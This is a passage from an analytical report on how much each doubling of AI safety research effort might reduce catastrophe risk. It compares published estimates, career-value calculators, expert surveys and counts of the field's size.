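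Taylor accepted the objection and added a correction factor, but used a different curve. In it, the contribution of each further researcher decays exponentially with the number already at work, and an estimate of how much effect would be lost by halving the field determines the rate of decay. Suppose halving the field would lose a third of its effect. If the effect of n researchers is proportional to 1 − e^(−kn), and N is the present number, then e^(−kN/2) must equal one half. The next researcher then contributes 46% as much as the average researcher, so the 100 microdooms in the example become 46.

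On that curve, doubling the field to 2,000 people raises the chance of averting disaster from 10% to 12.5% (an r of 2.8%). A second doubling raises it only to 13.3% (an r of 0.9%), and further growth achieves almost nothing. Under the commenter's rule, every doubling removes the same share of the risk. The two corrections can have similar implications for someone choosing a career today but opposite implications for whether a funder should try to make the field ten times larger.

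Another participant, who said they had not read Taylor's post, doubted that anyone could write down a production function for talent, meaning a formula for how much progress a given number of people will make. They thought logarithmic returns were probably right on average, but expected the true curve to have odd bends and stretches of increasing returns that only people doing the research could know about. They gave the example of a researcher a hundred times better than everyone else, who could never solve the problem alone but might do so as part of an organisation. On this view, whether a hundredfold increase in talent succeeds depends on how the talent is organised.

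The same participant thought that under a logarithmic rule, a hundredfold increase would be unlikely to succeed, because the starting probability is so low. That depends on r. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which cut the risk by 6% at r = 1%, by 29% at r = 5% and by half at r = 10%. The doubt about the curve itself is harder to answer. It matters little for an estimate of the effect of the next few researchers, because almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short stretch. It matters much more for estimates that apply the same r to many doublings.

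### The calculator's default of 5%

Hazem Hassan built the calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* as a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, while deciding whether to work on AI safety or start a business and give away the profits. The only framework Hassan had found for the effect of research was the one in the 2022 comment. Hassan was less confident in r than in any other parameter and wrote that "for now, I'll have to make it up".

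The calculator compares a career with donations to the charities that GiveWell recommends. Its default student graduates in May 2029 and works for 3.6 years, until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Junior researchers produce less than average, so Hassan counts each of the first two years as 0.30 of a full researcher-year and the remaining 1.6 years at a rate of 0.70, for a total of about 1.7 researcher-years. Hassan assumes that nobody else would have done 30% of this work, and describes that figure as a judgement call.

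The number of people at stake includes future generations. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI ends humanity, the expected number of future births is about 165 billion. Hassan assumes a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent, so half of those births count toward the total. Adding the 8 billion people alive today gives about 90 billion.

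The table below multiplies these inputs using the marginal formula.

| Input | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | |
| b, from r = 5% | 0.074 | |
| Share of cumulative effort | 1.7 / 15,000 | 0.063 microdooms |
| Share nobody else would have done | 30% | 0.019 microdooms |
| People at stake | 90 billion | 1,700 lives |
| GiveWell's cost of saving a life | $4,000 | $6.8 million |

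Hassan reports $13.6 million, twice as much. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, but the reported total comes from a spreadsheet, which may include a step that the written description leaves out. The gap is a reason to check the calculation before reusing the result, but it doesn't prove that there is a mistake.

Hassan values a donation to GiveWell's charities at about 74% of its amount, mainly because AI might soon end poverty and make the donation redundant. Matching the career would therefore take $18.4 million ($13.6 million divided by 0.74) donated at the career's midpoint, or $5.1 million for each of the 3.6 years.

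Hassan says that choosing a "very-skeptical" r of 3% lowers the yearly figure to $1 million. Since the value of a career is nearly proportional to r, the figure should fall only to about $3 million. Reaching $1 million takes an r of about 1%. The post's other sceptical case lowers the risk from 0.75% to 0.38%, the median estimate of a panel of forecasters with strong records, and this roughly halves the result to $2.5 million, as expected. Making both changes would still leave about $1.5 million. As with the total, something in the spreadsheet may explain the difference, but lowering r to 3% does not by itself account for a fall to $1 million.

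Hassan also describes an r below 3% as meaning that the field is nearly useless, which doesn't follow from the model. Reaching 15,000 researcher-years takes 13.9 doublings from the first researcher-year, and if each doubling cut the risk by 3%, the field has already removed about a third of the original risk. Elsewhere in the post, Hassan writes that the whole field might be lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3, depending on r. If the remaining risk is 0.75% and the formula has held since the first researcher-year, those totals correspond to values of r of about 0.3% and 11%. This range is much wider than 3 to 5%, and it probably better reflects how unsure Hassan was.

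The figure of 15,000 researcher-years is also uncertain. Past growth of 20% a year implies a total of 6,600. If the true total is closer to that, it would reach 15,000 after another four and a half years of the same growth, near the middle of the student's career. The 15,000 makes more sense as a forecast for that point than as a count of work already done. A forecast is also the better denominator for a student who won't begin until 2029.

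In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, told Hassan that the post was wrong to attribute a 0.75% risk to the group. The group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The post also cited a January 2026 forecast by the group of when AGI would arrive, but the group's actual forecast dated from January 2023. Hassan could not say where the 0.75% came from but suspected it was an unchecked result from an AI model that had helped to find sources. Hassan added a correction above the post, left the text unchanged, and warned that other numbers in it were probably wrong too. Hassan now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

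With r still at 5%, replacing 0.75% with 25% would multiply the effect of a career by 33 and raise the reported $13.6 million to about $450 million. Doubling the number of researchers would then remove 1.25 percentage points of risk instead of less than 0.04, and someone who accepted the smaller reduction because it sounded modest need not accept the larger one.

The member of Samotsvety thought that the other defaults looked about right, but hadn't checked all their sources. They had also made a separate estimate that came close to the calculator's corrected result. This supports r = 5% only weakly, because the comment doesn't give the inputs of that estimate, and different inputs can produce the same result. In this calculator, an r of 5% with a 30% share of work that nobody else would have done gives the same answer as an r of 1.5% with a 100% share.

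### Twenty points from 100,000 people

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* doesn't give a percentage per doubling, but one can be derived from its logarithmic model. In that model, an "ideal" workforce of 100,000 lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, and the next career averts 49 microdooms.

The effect of a doubling depends on the number of researchers from which we count the 20-point reduction. If we count from a single researcher, reaching 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, and each removes 1.2 points. Adding one person to the present 350 then averts 0.20 / (ln 100,000 × 350), or about 49.6 microdooms, which matches the essay's result. If we counted from the present 350 people instead, each doubling would remove 2.45 points and one more person would avert about 101 microdooms, twice the essay's figure.

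Converting 1.2 points into r requires a figure for the current risk. The essay assumes only that the risk is higher than 20%. r is 6% if the risk is exactly 20%, 2.4% if it is 50%, and 1.7% if it is 70%. Someone who uses the essay's model and is very worried about AI is therefore assuming a lower r than the calculator's default.

A reader asked whether one person would matter less if the ideal workforce were 10 million. In the logarithmic model, one person's effect would fall from 49 microdooms to about 35. The fall is this small because the ideal size enters the model only through a logarithm, whereas doubling the 20 points would double the effect. The essay offers no evidence for the 20 points, and its author calls the models "extremely naive and simple".

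A second model in the essay assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 points in a straight line, so that every added person averts about 10 microdooms. Later doublings therefore remove more risk, because they add more people. The next doubling, to 700 people, removes only 0.36 points, which is an r of 1.8% for someone who starts at a 20% risk, while the doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 removes more than 5 points. Under this model, an evaluation of the field's next doubling would show very little reduction in risk, even though growth to 10,000 people would eventually remove 10 points.

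The essay concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. The calculator, with its original risk of 0.75%, gives 0.019. The logarithmic model's 49 is about 2,600 times as high, and almost none of that comes from a disagreement about r:

- The risk is at least 20% in the essay and 0.75% in the calculator, a factor of 27.
- One person is 1/350 of the effort in the essay, while the student supplies 1.7 of 15,000 researcher-years in the calculator, a factor of 25.
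- The essay doesn't reduce the result for work that somebody else would have done, and the calculator keeps only 30% of it, a factor of 3.3.
- The effect of a doubling, as a share of the risk, differs by a factor of only 1.2.

Using the corrected risk of 25% removes the first factor but not the others. Two people who agree about r and the risk can therefore still differ by a factor of about 80 on the value of a career, because they count effort differently and disagree about who would otherwise do the job.

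### When the inputs depend on each other

Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey built a model that combines users' own probabilities to estimate the chance that one more researcher averts an existential catastrophe. Two of the quantities in the model are the size of the safety community when advanced AI arrives and the number of researchers the community eventually gains when one person joins now. The second can be greater than one, since early researchers train and attract others.

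A user found that the model gave an oddly high chance of averting catastrophe and traced this to an assumption that the number of people an early researcher brings into the field is independent of the field's eventual size. The user thought both could vary by orders of magnitude and depended on how long AI takes to arrive. If it takes a long time, one early researcher may bring in many others, but the field will also be much larger by then.

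A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. If it arrives early, the final community has 1,000 people, and adding one person now means one more at the end, an increase of 0.1%. If it arrives late, the final community has 100,000 people, and adding one now means ten more, an increase of 0.01%. The average increase is 0.055%. A model that treats the size of the final community and the number of extra people as independent also gives weight to a world in which one newcomer leads to ten extra researchers in a community of only 1,000, so its average is 0.28%, about five times too high.

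The user suggested asking a single question instead, about the fraction by which adding one person will enlarge the community. The reply accepted the objection and agreed that combining the two quantities was the easiest fix, with a model that tracked time explicitly as a more complicated alternative. An earlier, cruder version had used something like the median of each quantity, which reduced the problem but missed real cases in which several quantities take extreme values together.

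The answer to the single question is the 1/E in the per-doubling formula, measured when AI arrives. If each current researcher brings in newcomers at the same rate, adding one person to a field of 1,100 makes it 1/1,100 larger at every later date, so an analyst can use today's headcount. If early researchers influence the field's growth much more than later ones, using today's headcount understates their effect. If new staff arrive mainly because AI companies decide to hire them, the field's size won't depend much on who joined in 2026, and a researcher added now will be a much smaller fraction of the field when AI arrives.

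Other inputs to these models also depend on each other. If AGI arrives later, the calculator automatically gives its student more working years. But the stock of other people's work also grows in that time, which lowers the student's share. An estimate that includes the longer career but not the larger stock will overstate the benefit of a late AGI.

### Spending a share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of GDP people should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, even if they care only about their own lives. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. The right amount to spend then depends on how much risk the money removes.

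His model has a one-time extinction risk, which arrives after a period of T years. If x is the share of GDP spent on mitigation each year, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, 1% in his baseline. Unlimited spending could remove a share φ of that risk, which he sets at 0.5. The constant a measures how well spending works. He sets it through ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. His baseline values, ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, give a = 6.93.

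Jones gives no evidence for the values of φ or ξ. Instead, he runs 10 million simulations in which φ ranges from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99, with every value in each range equally likely. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Most of the zeros are cases where the risk is low and spending is ineffective. Starting from his baseline, dividing ξ by five would make zero spending the best choice.

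In a rough first calculation, Jones considers it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.01% of its level. That is an elasticity (b) of 0.01, or an r of 0.7%. In the full model, the elasticity is 0.275 at the baseline optimum, where society spends 15.8% of GDP. Doubling spending from there would remove about 17% of the remaining risk.

Those two values differ because the elasticity in his model depends on how much society already spends. At low levels, each extra dollar removes about the same amount of risk, so doubling a small budget achieves little. Doubling spending from 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP cuts the risk by 0.3%, from 1% to 2% by 3.2%, and from 5% to 10% by 12%. The model gives an r of 5% only when spending is near 1.6% of GDP. At higher levels of spending, the effect of doubling eventually declines, because spending can remove at most half of the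 risk.

The present safety field is at the far low end of this curve. If each of 1,100 researchers cost $1 million a year, a deliberately high figure, the total would be about 0.004% of US GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, doubling that spending for ten years would cut the risk by only about 0.01%, several hundred times less than the calculator's 5%. He still finds very large spending worthwhile because so many lives are at stake and because, in his model, returns to the early dollars barely diminish as spending grows.

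This doesn't show that r is 0.01% today. Jones chose an exponential curve for convenience and calibrated it by asking what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, so it may be badly wrong about the first few billion dollars. If the easiest and most valuable safety research comes first, which is a premise of the argument for logarithmic returns, his curve understates what the present field achieves. But someone who cites his paper to support more safety funding should not also assume an r of 5% at today's scale, because the paper's conclusion and that figure rest on incompatible assumptions about early spending.

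### The proposed values together

The next table converts these figures into a relative reduction per doubling. Where the original figure is in percentage points, r depends on the current risk, so the table also lists the risk used. It includes Kwa's assumed baseline of 10% for comparison.

| Source | Figure as given | What doubles | r | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 10% chance that the field averts disaster | Headcount | 2.8%, if halving the field would lose a third of its effect | One of several opinions in a table |
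| The 2022 comment | 5 to 10% per doubling | Cumulative effort | 5 to 10% | None; a condition for results close to Taylor's |
| Kwa | 10% of a problem per doubling | Resources | 10% | Stipulated |
| Microdooms essay, logarithmic model | 20 points from 100,000 people | Headcount | 6% at a 20% risk, 2.4% at a 50% risk | Assumed total reduction |
| Microdooms essay, linear model | 10 points from growth to 10,000 people | Headcount | 1.8% for the next doubling, at a 20% risk | Assumed total reduction |
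| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, default | 5% per doubling | Cumulative effort | 5% | The 2022 comment |
| The same, sceptical case | 3% per doubling | Cumulative effort | 3% | The author's judgement |
| Jones, rough calculation | Elasticity of at least 0.01 | Spending | At least 0.7% | "Seems plausible" |
| Jones, full model | φ = 0.5, ξ = 0.5 | Spending | 0.3% from 0.1% of GDP, 17% from 15.8% of GDP | Assumed parameters |

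Several of the values lie between 2 and 10%, but they are not all independent. The calculator's default comes from the comment, and the comment's range is the one that roughly preserves Taylor's answer. Kwa's 10% and the microdooms essay's 20 points are round numbers chosen to illustrate a method. None of these figures is based on observations of what safety research has achieved, so combining or averaging them would not reduce the uncertainty about r.

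Karnofsky warned against relying on numbers of this kind in 2011. He argued that an expected value calculated from guesses must be adjusted towards what one would have believed without the calculation, and that adjustments which look conservative are usually still too small. For example, suppose a reader's own best estimate of r is 1%, give or take a factor of 3, and the reader thinks a published estimate of 5% could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. Weighting the two estimates by their precision on a logarithmic scale raises the reader's estimate only to about 1.3%.

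Taylor and Hassan needed only a rough figure for their decisions. Given Hassan's reported total, someone who could otherwise donate $100,000 a year to GiveWell's charities should prefer a career in AI safety unless r is below about 0.1%, so it makes little difference to that person whether r is 3% or 10%. This assumes that the research does more good than harm, which Hassan took for granted until a commenter questioned it. A funder deciding whether doubling the field is worth the cost, or whether the money would do more good in another part of AI safety, needs a much more accurate figure. Hassan asked readers for better numbers, especially for tractability, but nobody who replied proposed another value for it.

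## What surveys of experts can show

Instead of choosing a value for r, an author could ask experts for one. But most surveys of AI researchers measure R, the probability of a catastrophe. Someone who answers 20% may think that doubling the safety effort would lower the risk to 19%, or to 10%, and the answer doesn't show which. No published survey seems to have included a question about r. A few questions compare the expected future with one in which people do far more or far less safety work, and these are the most useful for estimating r.

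### A world with enough research

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and 44 replied. His first question was how likely it is that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". The second gave a different cause, "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

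Bensinger told respondents that enough research meant ten thousand top researchers, well managed and coordinated, working for 200 years before AGI arrives, with nothing else in the world changed. An answer to the first question is therefore an estimate of the total risk that technical research could remove. The median estimate was 20 percentage points.

The total doesn't indicate how tractable a respondent thinks the problem is. One person answered 1.9% and 2%, which suggests they think research could remove nearly all of a small risk. Another answered 20% and 90%, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but much else had to go right too. The second person expects research to remove about ten times as many percentage points, but a far smaller share of the risk.

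To calculate r from such answers, we need to know how many times the amount of research doubles. Bensinger's imagined effort comes to 2 million researcher-years. If humanity would otherwise do 15,000, the calculator's figure, that is about seven doublings, and the two respondents' answers imply an r of 35% and 3.5%. If humanity would otherwise do 250,000, it is only three doublings, and the same answers imply 63% and 8%. The survey didn't ask how much research people expected to happen anyway.

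Respondents also imagined different research efforts. One pictured alignment research being "much better" rather than ideal. Another answered 15% and 30%, assuming that the researchers would give a blueprint to AI developers who might ignore it. This respondent would have answered 30% to both questions if the researchers had built the system themselves. A few people gave a higher answer to the first question than to the second, because technical research might also prevent disasters not caused by misaligned AI. For them, dividing the first answer by the second gives a share above 100%.

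Even a precise estimate of the total risk reduction would not show how much each doubling contributes. Research might remove the 20 points evenly over seven doublings, or nearly all of them in the last two, and someone deciding whether to double the field now would need to know which.

### Without one community's work

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers. Of the 135 people they contacted, 75 replied. Clarke and colleagues mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers thought most likely, but they also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. In addition, they asked what the probability would be if AI safety and governance received no more money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, the movements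 from which much of the field had grown.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the median estimate as about 10%, rising to about 25% without that work. Clarke gave the means as 23% and 32%. The medians imply that respondents expected these movements to remove 60% of the risk that would otherwise remain, while the means imply 28%. Neither figure necessarily matches what a typical respondent believed. Finding that would require dividing each respondent's estimate with the work by their estimate without it, then taking the median of those ratios.

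This comparison is more useful to a funder because it concerns real future work rather than an imaginary 200-year project. But the question still doesn't specify an amount of effort. If companies and governments would do half of all safety work anyway, removing the movements' work would undo one doubling. If others would do very little, removing it could undo several doublings. Many respondents were also estimating the value of their own profession, and most people who had concluded that safety work achieves nothing would have left it or never joined.

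### Christiano's halving of the risk

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came closer to the model in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said that the value of safety work depends on the fraction of the future's expected value lost by failing to align AI, multiplied by the elasticity of that loss to effort, which is b in the formula. He put the loss at 10%, a number he said he had made up, and thought that a good theoretical understanding and enough well-informed people might cut it to 5%. Rohin Shah, who summarised the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that concerted effort by longtermists could achieve this cut.

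A cut from 10% to 5% halves the loss. If that takes n doublings of effort, r is 1 − 0.5^(1/n). The table shows r for one, three and seven doublings, alongside the reductions from the 2020 survey.

| Doublings of effort | r if the risk falls by 28% (2020 means) | r if it falls by half (Christiano) | r if it falls by 60% (2020 medians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 21% | 26% |
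| 7 | 4.6% | 9% | 12% |

Christiano described the effort he had in mind as a thousand people working full time for 20 years, or 20,000 researcher-years. Adding that much work is one doubling (r = 50%) if the field had already done 20,000 researcher-years by 2019, three doublings (r = 21%) if it had done about 2,900, and seven (r = 9%) if it had done about 160. The calculator assumes the field had done only 15,000 by 2026, so an r of 50% looks too high. Choosing between 21% and 9% requires an estimate of how much work the field had done by 2019.

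He also estimated that a marginal person could easily contribute a thousandth of the five-point cut, or one part in 20,000, which is the average contribution of his thousand people. If the effort amounts to three doublings and r is constant, the first person to join for 20 years removes nearly five times as much risk. His estimate is therefore low by the standards of the per-doubling model, though "easily" suggests he meant it cautiously.

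Christiano told his interviewers that they would get different numbers if they asked again, and that his answers varied more from day to day than his views did. The 10% also covered only a narrow problem, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failing to align AI would make the future 10 or 20% worse in expectation. If the loss is 20% and three doublings still remove five percentage points, r is 9%, but if they still remove half the loss, r stays at 21%. We can't tell from a single pair of numbers which he would have expected.

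AI Impacts also interviewed Shah and the economist Robin Hanson. Shah thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without more intervention by longtermists. Their additional work could therefore remove at most about 10 percentage points of risk, but Shah didn't estimate how much it would remove. Hanson thought perhaps a hundred people should pay attention to the problem, because effort becomes much more effective once the danger is clear or researchers have a concrete design to work on. On his view, r depends on the date. Doubling the field would have achieved little in 2019 but could achieve much more now that researchers can study highly capable systems directly.

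### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the mean probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 34.1% and the median was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

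These answers can supply R, with some care, because the question didn't specify AI as the cause and several respondents doubted that permanent disempowerment would always be a disaster. With 1,100 researchers and r at 5%, one more researcher averts about 9 microdooms if the risk is 14% and about 34 if it is 50%. The estimated value of a career therefore varies nearly fourfold across the middle half of this fairly like-minded group, even with r held fixed.

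Respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to various dangers, on a scale from −2 to +2. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources, while takeover by humans using AI scored +0.78. When asked to pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, 15% of respondents chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. The survey didn't ask how much a larger field would reduce the risk.

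These answers could mean that the field's leaders think r is low for technical research. They could equally mean that technical research already has more staff than the alternatives, which lowers the value of one more person even if r is high. A commenter on the results also pointed out that the question about resources was ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted everything to grow, while others may have been dividing a fixed budget and had to mark something down. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while the rest leaned clearly towards fewer.

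The organisers concluded from memos written for the event that attendees broadly agreed the field is short of talent rather than money. A talent shortage makes it harder to double the number of researchers by spending more, but it doesn't show how much a doubling would reduce risk. It might also mean that new recruits are less productive than current staff. If they produce half as much on average, doubling the headcount raises total output by only 50%. An r of 5% per doubling of output then becomes about 3% per doubling of headcount.

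The same commenter thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and noted that they had received memos promoting some of the priorities they later endorsed. The organisers replied that many people probably answered before reading the memos. How respondents are selected would also matter in a survey about r, because people who run safety organisations have reasons to believe that larger ones would help.

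### Forecasts under stated conditions

If a forecaster estimated the risk of catastrophe at two specified levels of safety staffing or funding, r could be calculated from the two estimates. Nobody appears to have published such a forecast. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed "conditional trees", sets of questions about earlier events that would most change experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe. The events included an AI causing administrative disempowerment before 2030 and revenue from deep learning doubling every two years. The number of safety researchers was not among these examples.

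FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* do vary the funding. They concern one grant proposal from Timaeus, an alignment research group, and forecast whether the work will produce publicly documented results in the near term. Such a forecast has the advantage that it can be checked within a few years, but converting it into r would also require estimating how much those results reduce the risk of catastrophe.

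*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives much larger differences in the risk of AI takeover, depending on political will and institutional support. It estimates the risk at 7% under Plan A, the most favourable case, and 75% under Plan E, where there is almost no dedicated effort. At r = 5%, reducing the risk from 75% to 7% through growth in effort alone would take 46 doublings. If Greenblatt's estimates are roughly right and r is near 5%, the conditions in which researchers work matter far more than any plausible increase in their number. A higher r is appropriate if more researchers would also help create political will, because a doubling would then change those conditions too.

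A forecast conditional on the size of the field could still mislead, because governments and donors are likely to fund more safety researchers when AI looks more dangerous. Suppose that if AI looks dangerous, the field doubles and the risk falls from 35% to 30%, while if AI looks safe, the field stays small and the risk is 10%. A forecaster would correctly report a 30% risk given a large field and 10% given a small one, even though the growth reduced the risk. To estimate r, forecasters have to imagine someone doubling the field while everything else starts out the same.

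### How far to trust the answers

The two surveys of safety researchers were only nine months apart, but their results differ enough to worry anyone relying on them. The 2020 question covered catastrophes from war and deliberate misuse as well as from misaligned AI, so it should have received higher answers than Bensinger's second question, but its median was 10% and his was 30%. At least 5 of his 44 respondents worked at MIRI, compared with at least 1 of 75 in the 2020 survey, and the mean answer from MIRI was 80%. The 2020 survey also offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger thought his known pessimism might also have influenced people.

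*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. Forecasters can normally justify a probability with similar past events or a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI has neither, so estimates rest on personal judgement and vary enormously. Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 forecasters with strong records and 89 experts deliberated over several months of 2022, according to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The strong forecasters' median was 0.38%.

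Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right, because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's record. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who knows them too but never reports anything below 1%. With one standard scoring rule, reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who find AI frightening are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Discussion doesn't seem to remove the disagreement, since few participants in the tournament changed their minds.

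One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would increase the risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, argues that people who dismiss the danger must either be confident that it is negligible or think it right to ignore a risk that isn't, and that both positions are unreasonable. This is a good reason to fund some safety research without a precise probability, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether to fund 1,000 researchers or 10,000, a choice for which r matters.

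Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using forecasts in public policy, where governments must justify restrictions to the people they burden. They accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, so a student choosing a career or a donor choosing a grant can use a rough guess without contradicting them.

Their criticism may apply less strongly to r than to R. Human extinction has no close precedent, but people have often doubled the effort devoted to a research problem, and economists have measured the results in other fields. A second reader's comment on the essay suggests that r is harder to estimate in another respect. The reader wrote that policymakers need to know the effects of an intervention, not just the probability of doom, and that AI has no clear baseline without safety work because companies make their systems more controllable to sell them. A survey respondent who counts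 that work as safety research will think the field is already large and that doubling it is a huge undertaking, while one who counts only people employed to prevent catastrophes will imagine a much smaller change.

### Asking for r directly

A good question would have to define the catastrophe, the period and the kind of effort, and state what would happen without the extra work. It should ask for the relative change in risk, not for two separate probabilities. Above 10%, the 2020 survey's options went up in steps of five percentage points, so someone who put the risk at 20% couldn't have reported that a doubling would lower it to 19%. Respondents should also be able to say that more research would increase the risk. Asking about a second doubling would test whether r stays constant. The wording could be:

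> Safety work means all research by people whose main aim is to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Let N be your best estimate of the total researcher-years of safety work that people will have done by the end of 2035, including all past work. Suppose a donor pays for enough additional researchers, of the same average quality and starting in January 2027, to raise that total to 2N, and nothing else changes except as a result of their work. By what percentage of its original level would this raise or lower the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100? Please state N, and answer again for a total of 4N.

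## What the growth of the field can show

Far more people work on AI safety now than in 2022. If each doubling of their effort removes 5 to 10% of the risk, that growth should already have made a catastrophe somewhat less likely. Checking this would require measuring both how much the field has grown and how much the risk has changed, but only a rough measurement of the field's growth exists.

### Counting people

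The 2026 calculator's figure of 1,100 people matches the total in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post by Stephen McAleese. He listed the AI safety organisations he could find, noted when each began, and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents. For each estimate, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. His totals for 2025 are about 600 people in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 people in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

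Many of these people aren't researchers. The non-technical list includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. If r refers only to technical research, E should be 600, which raises the effect of an added researcher in the earlier worked example from 6.7 microdooms to about 12. McAleese also lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but one of its employees thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions.

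Most readers who doubted McAleese's count thought it was too low. A university researcher in technical safety commented that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many others do the same work without the label. McAleese counted 30 technical people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought the team had more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising the figures for past years, as if he were finding people he had missed. Based on that pattern, the reader suggested that McAleese is now undercounting by 50 to 100%, which would put the field at roughly 1,650 to 2,200 people. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* reports a broader estimate by 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", including researchers at major companies and universities.

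If McAleese missed the same share of the field in both years, the number of doublings since 2022 stays the same, but the effect of one more researcher is smaller. With 3,000 people instead of 1,100, that effect falls from 6.7 microdooms to 2.5.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. One more year of growth at McAleese's fitted rates, 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, would give about 1,400 people. The true figure could be much higher, because by one estimate research fellowships alone will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, though some of them will leave the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people.

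### How many doublings

Growth from 400 to 1,100 people is 1.46 doublings, or about 40% a year. That is faster than McAleese's fitted rates, partly because he included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, so some of the apparent growth comes from more complete counting.

McAleese's 2025 tables allow a more consistent comparison. The listed organisations that existed in 2022 total about 680 people, and those active in 2025 total about 1,090, which is 0.7 doublings. This understates the growth because McAleese assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since its founding, which he accepts makes the early numbers too high. For 2015 his method gives about 50 people, but a reader who was around then remembered at most 30. Growth since 2022 was probably between 0.7 and 1.5 doublings.

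Multiplying each organisation's staff by its years of activity gives about 6,400 staff-years of accumulated work by the end of 2025. This is close to the 6,600 researcher-years that steady growth of 20% a year would imply, and less than half of the calculator's 15,000. The total is too high for the listed organisations because it overstates their early staffing, but it leaves out everyone McAleese missed.

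The number of published AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. One count used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences by title and abstract. It classified 48 papers from 2022 as AI safety, and 744 from 2025. Only about 16% of the safety papers from 2026 had a detectable link to an established safety organisation or funder, which supports the view that McAleese's method misses many people. The table shows what this report's model predicts for each measure of growth.

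| What doubles | By 2022 | By 2025 | Doublings | Fall in risk at r = 5% | Fall in risk at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount, McAleese's two separate counts | 400 | 1,100 | 1.5 | 7% | 14% |
| Headcount, his 2025 tables for both years | 680 | 1,090 | 0.7 | 3% | 7% |
| Staff-years to date, his 2025 tables | 3,300 | 6,400 | 1.0 | 5% | 10% |
| Safety papers since 2019 | 114 | 1,329 | 3.5 | 17% | 31% |

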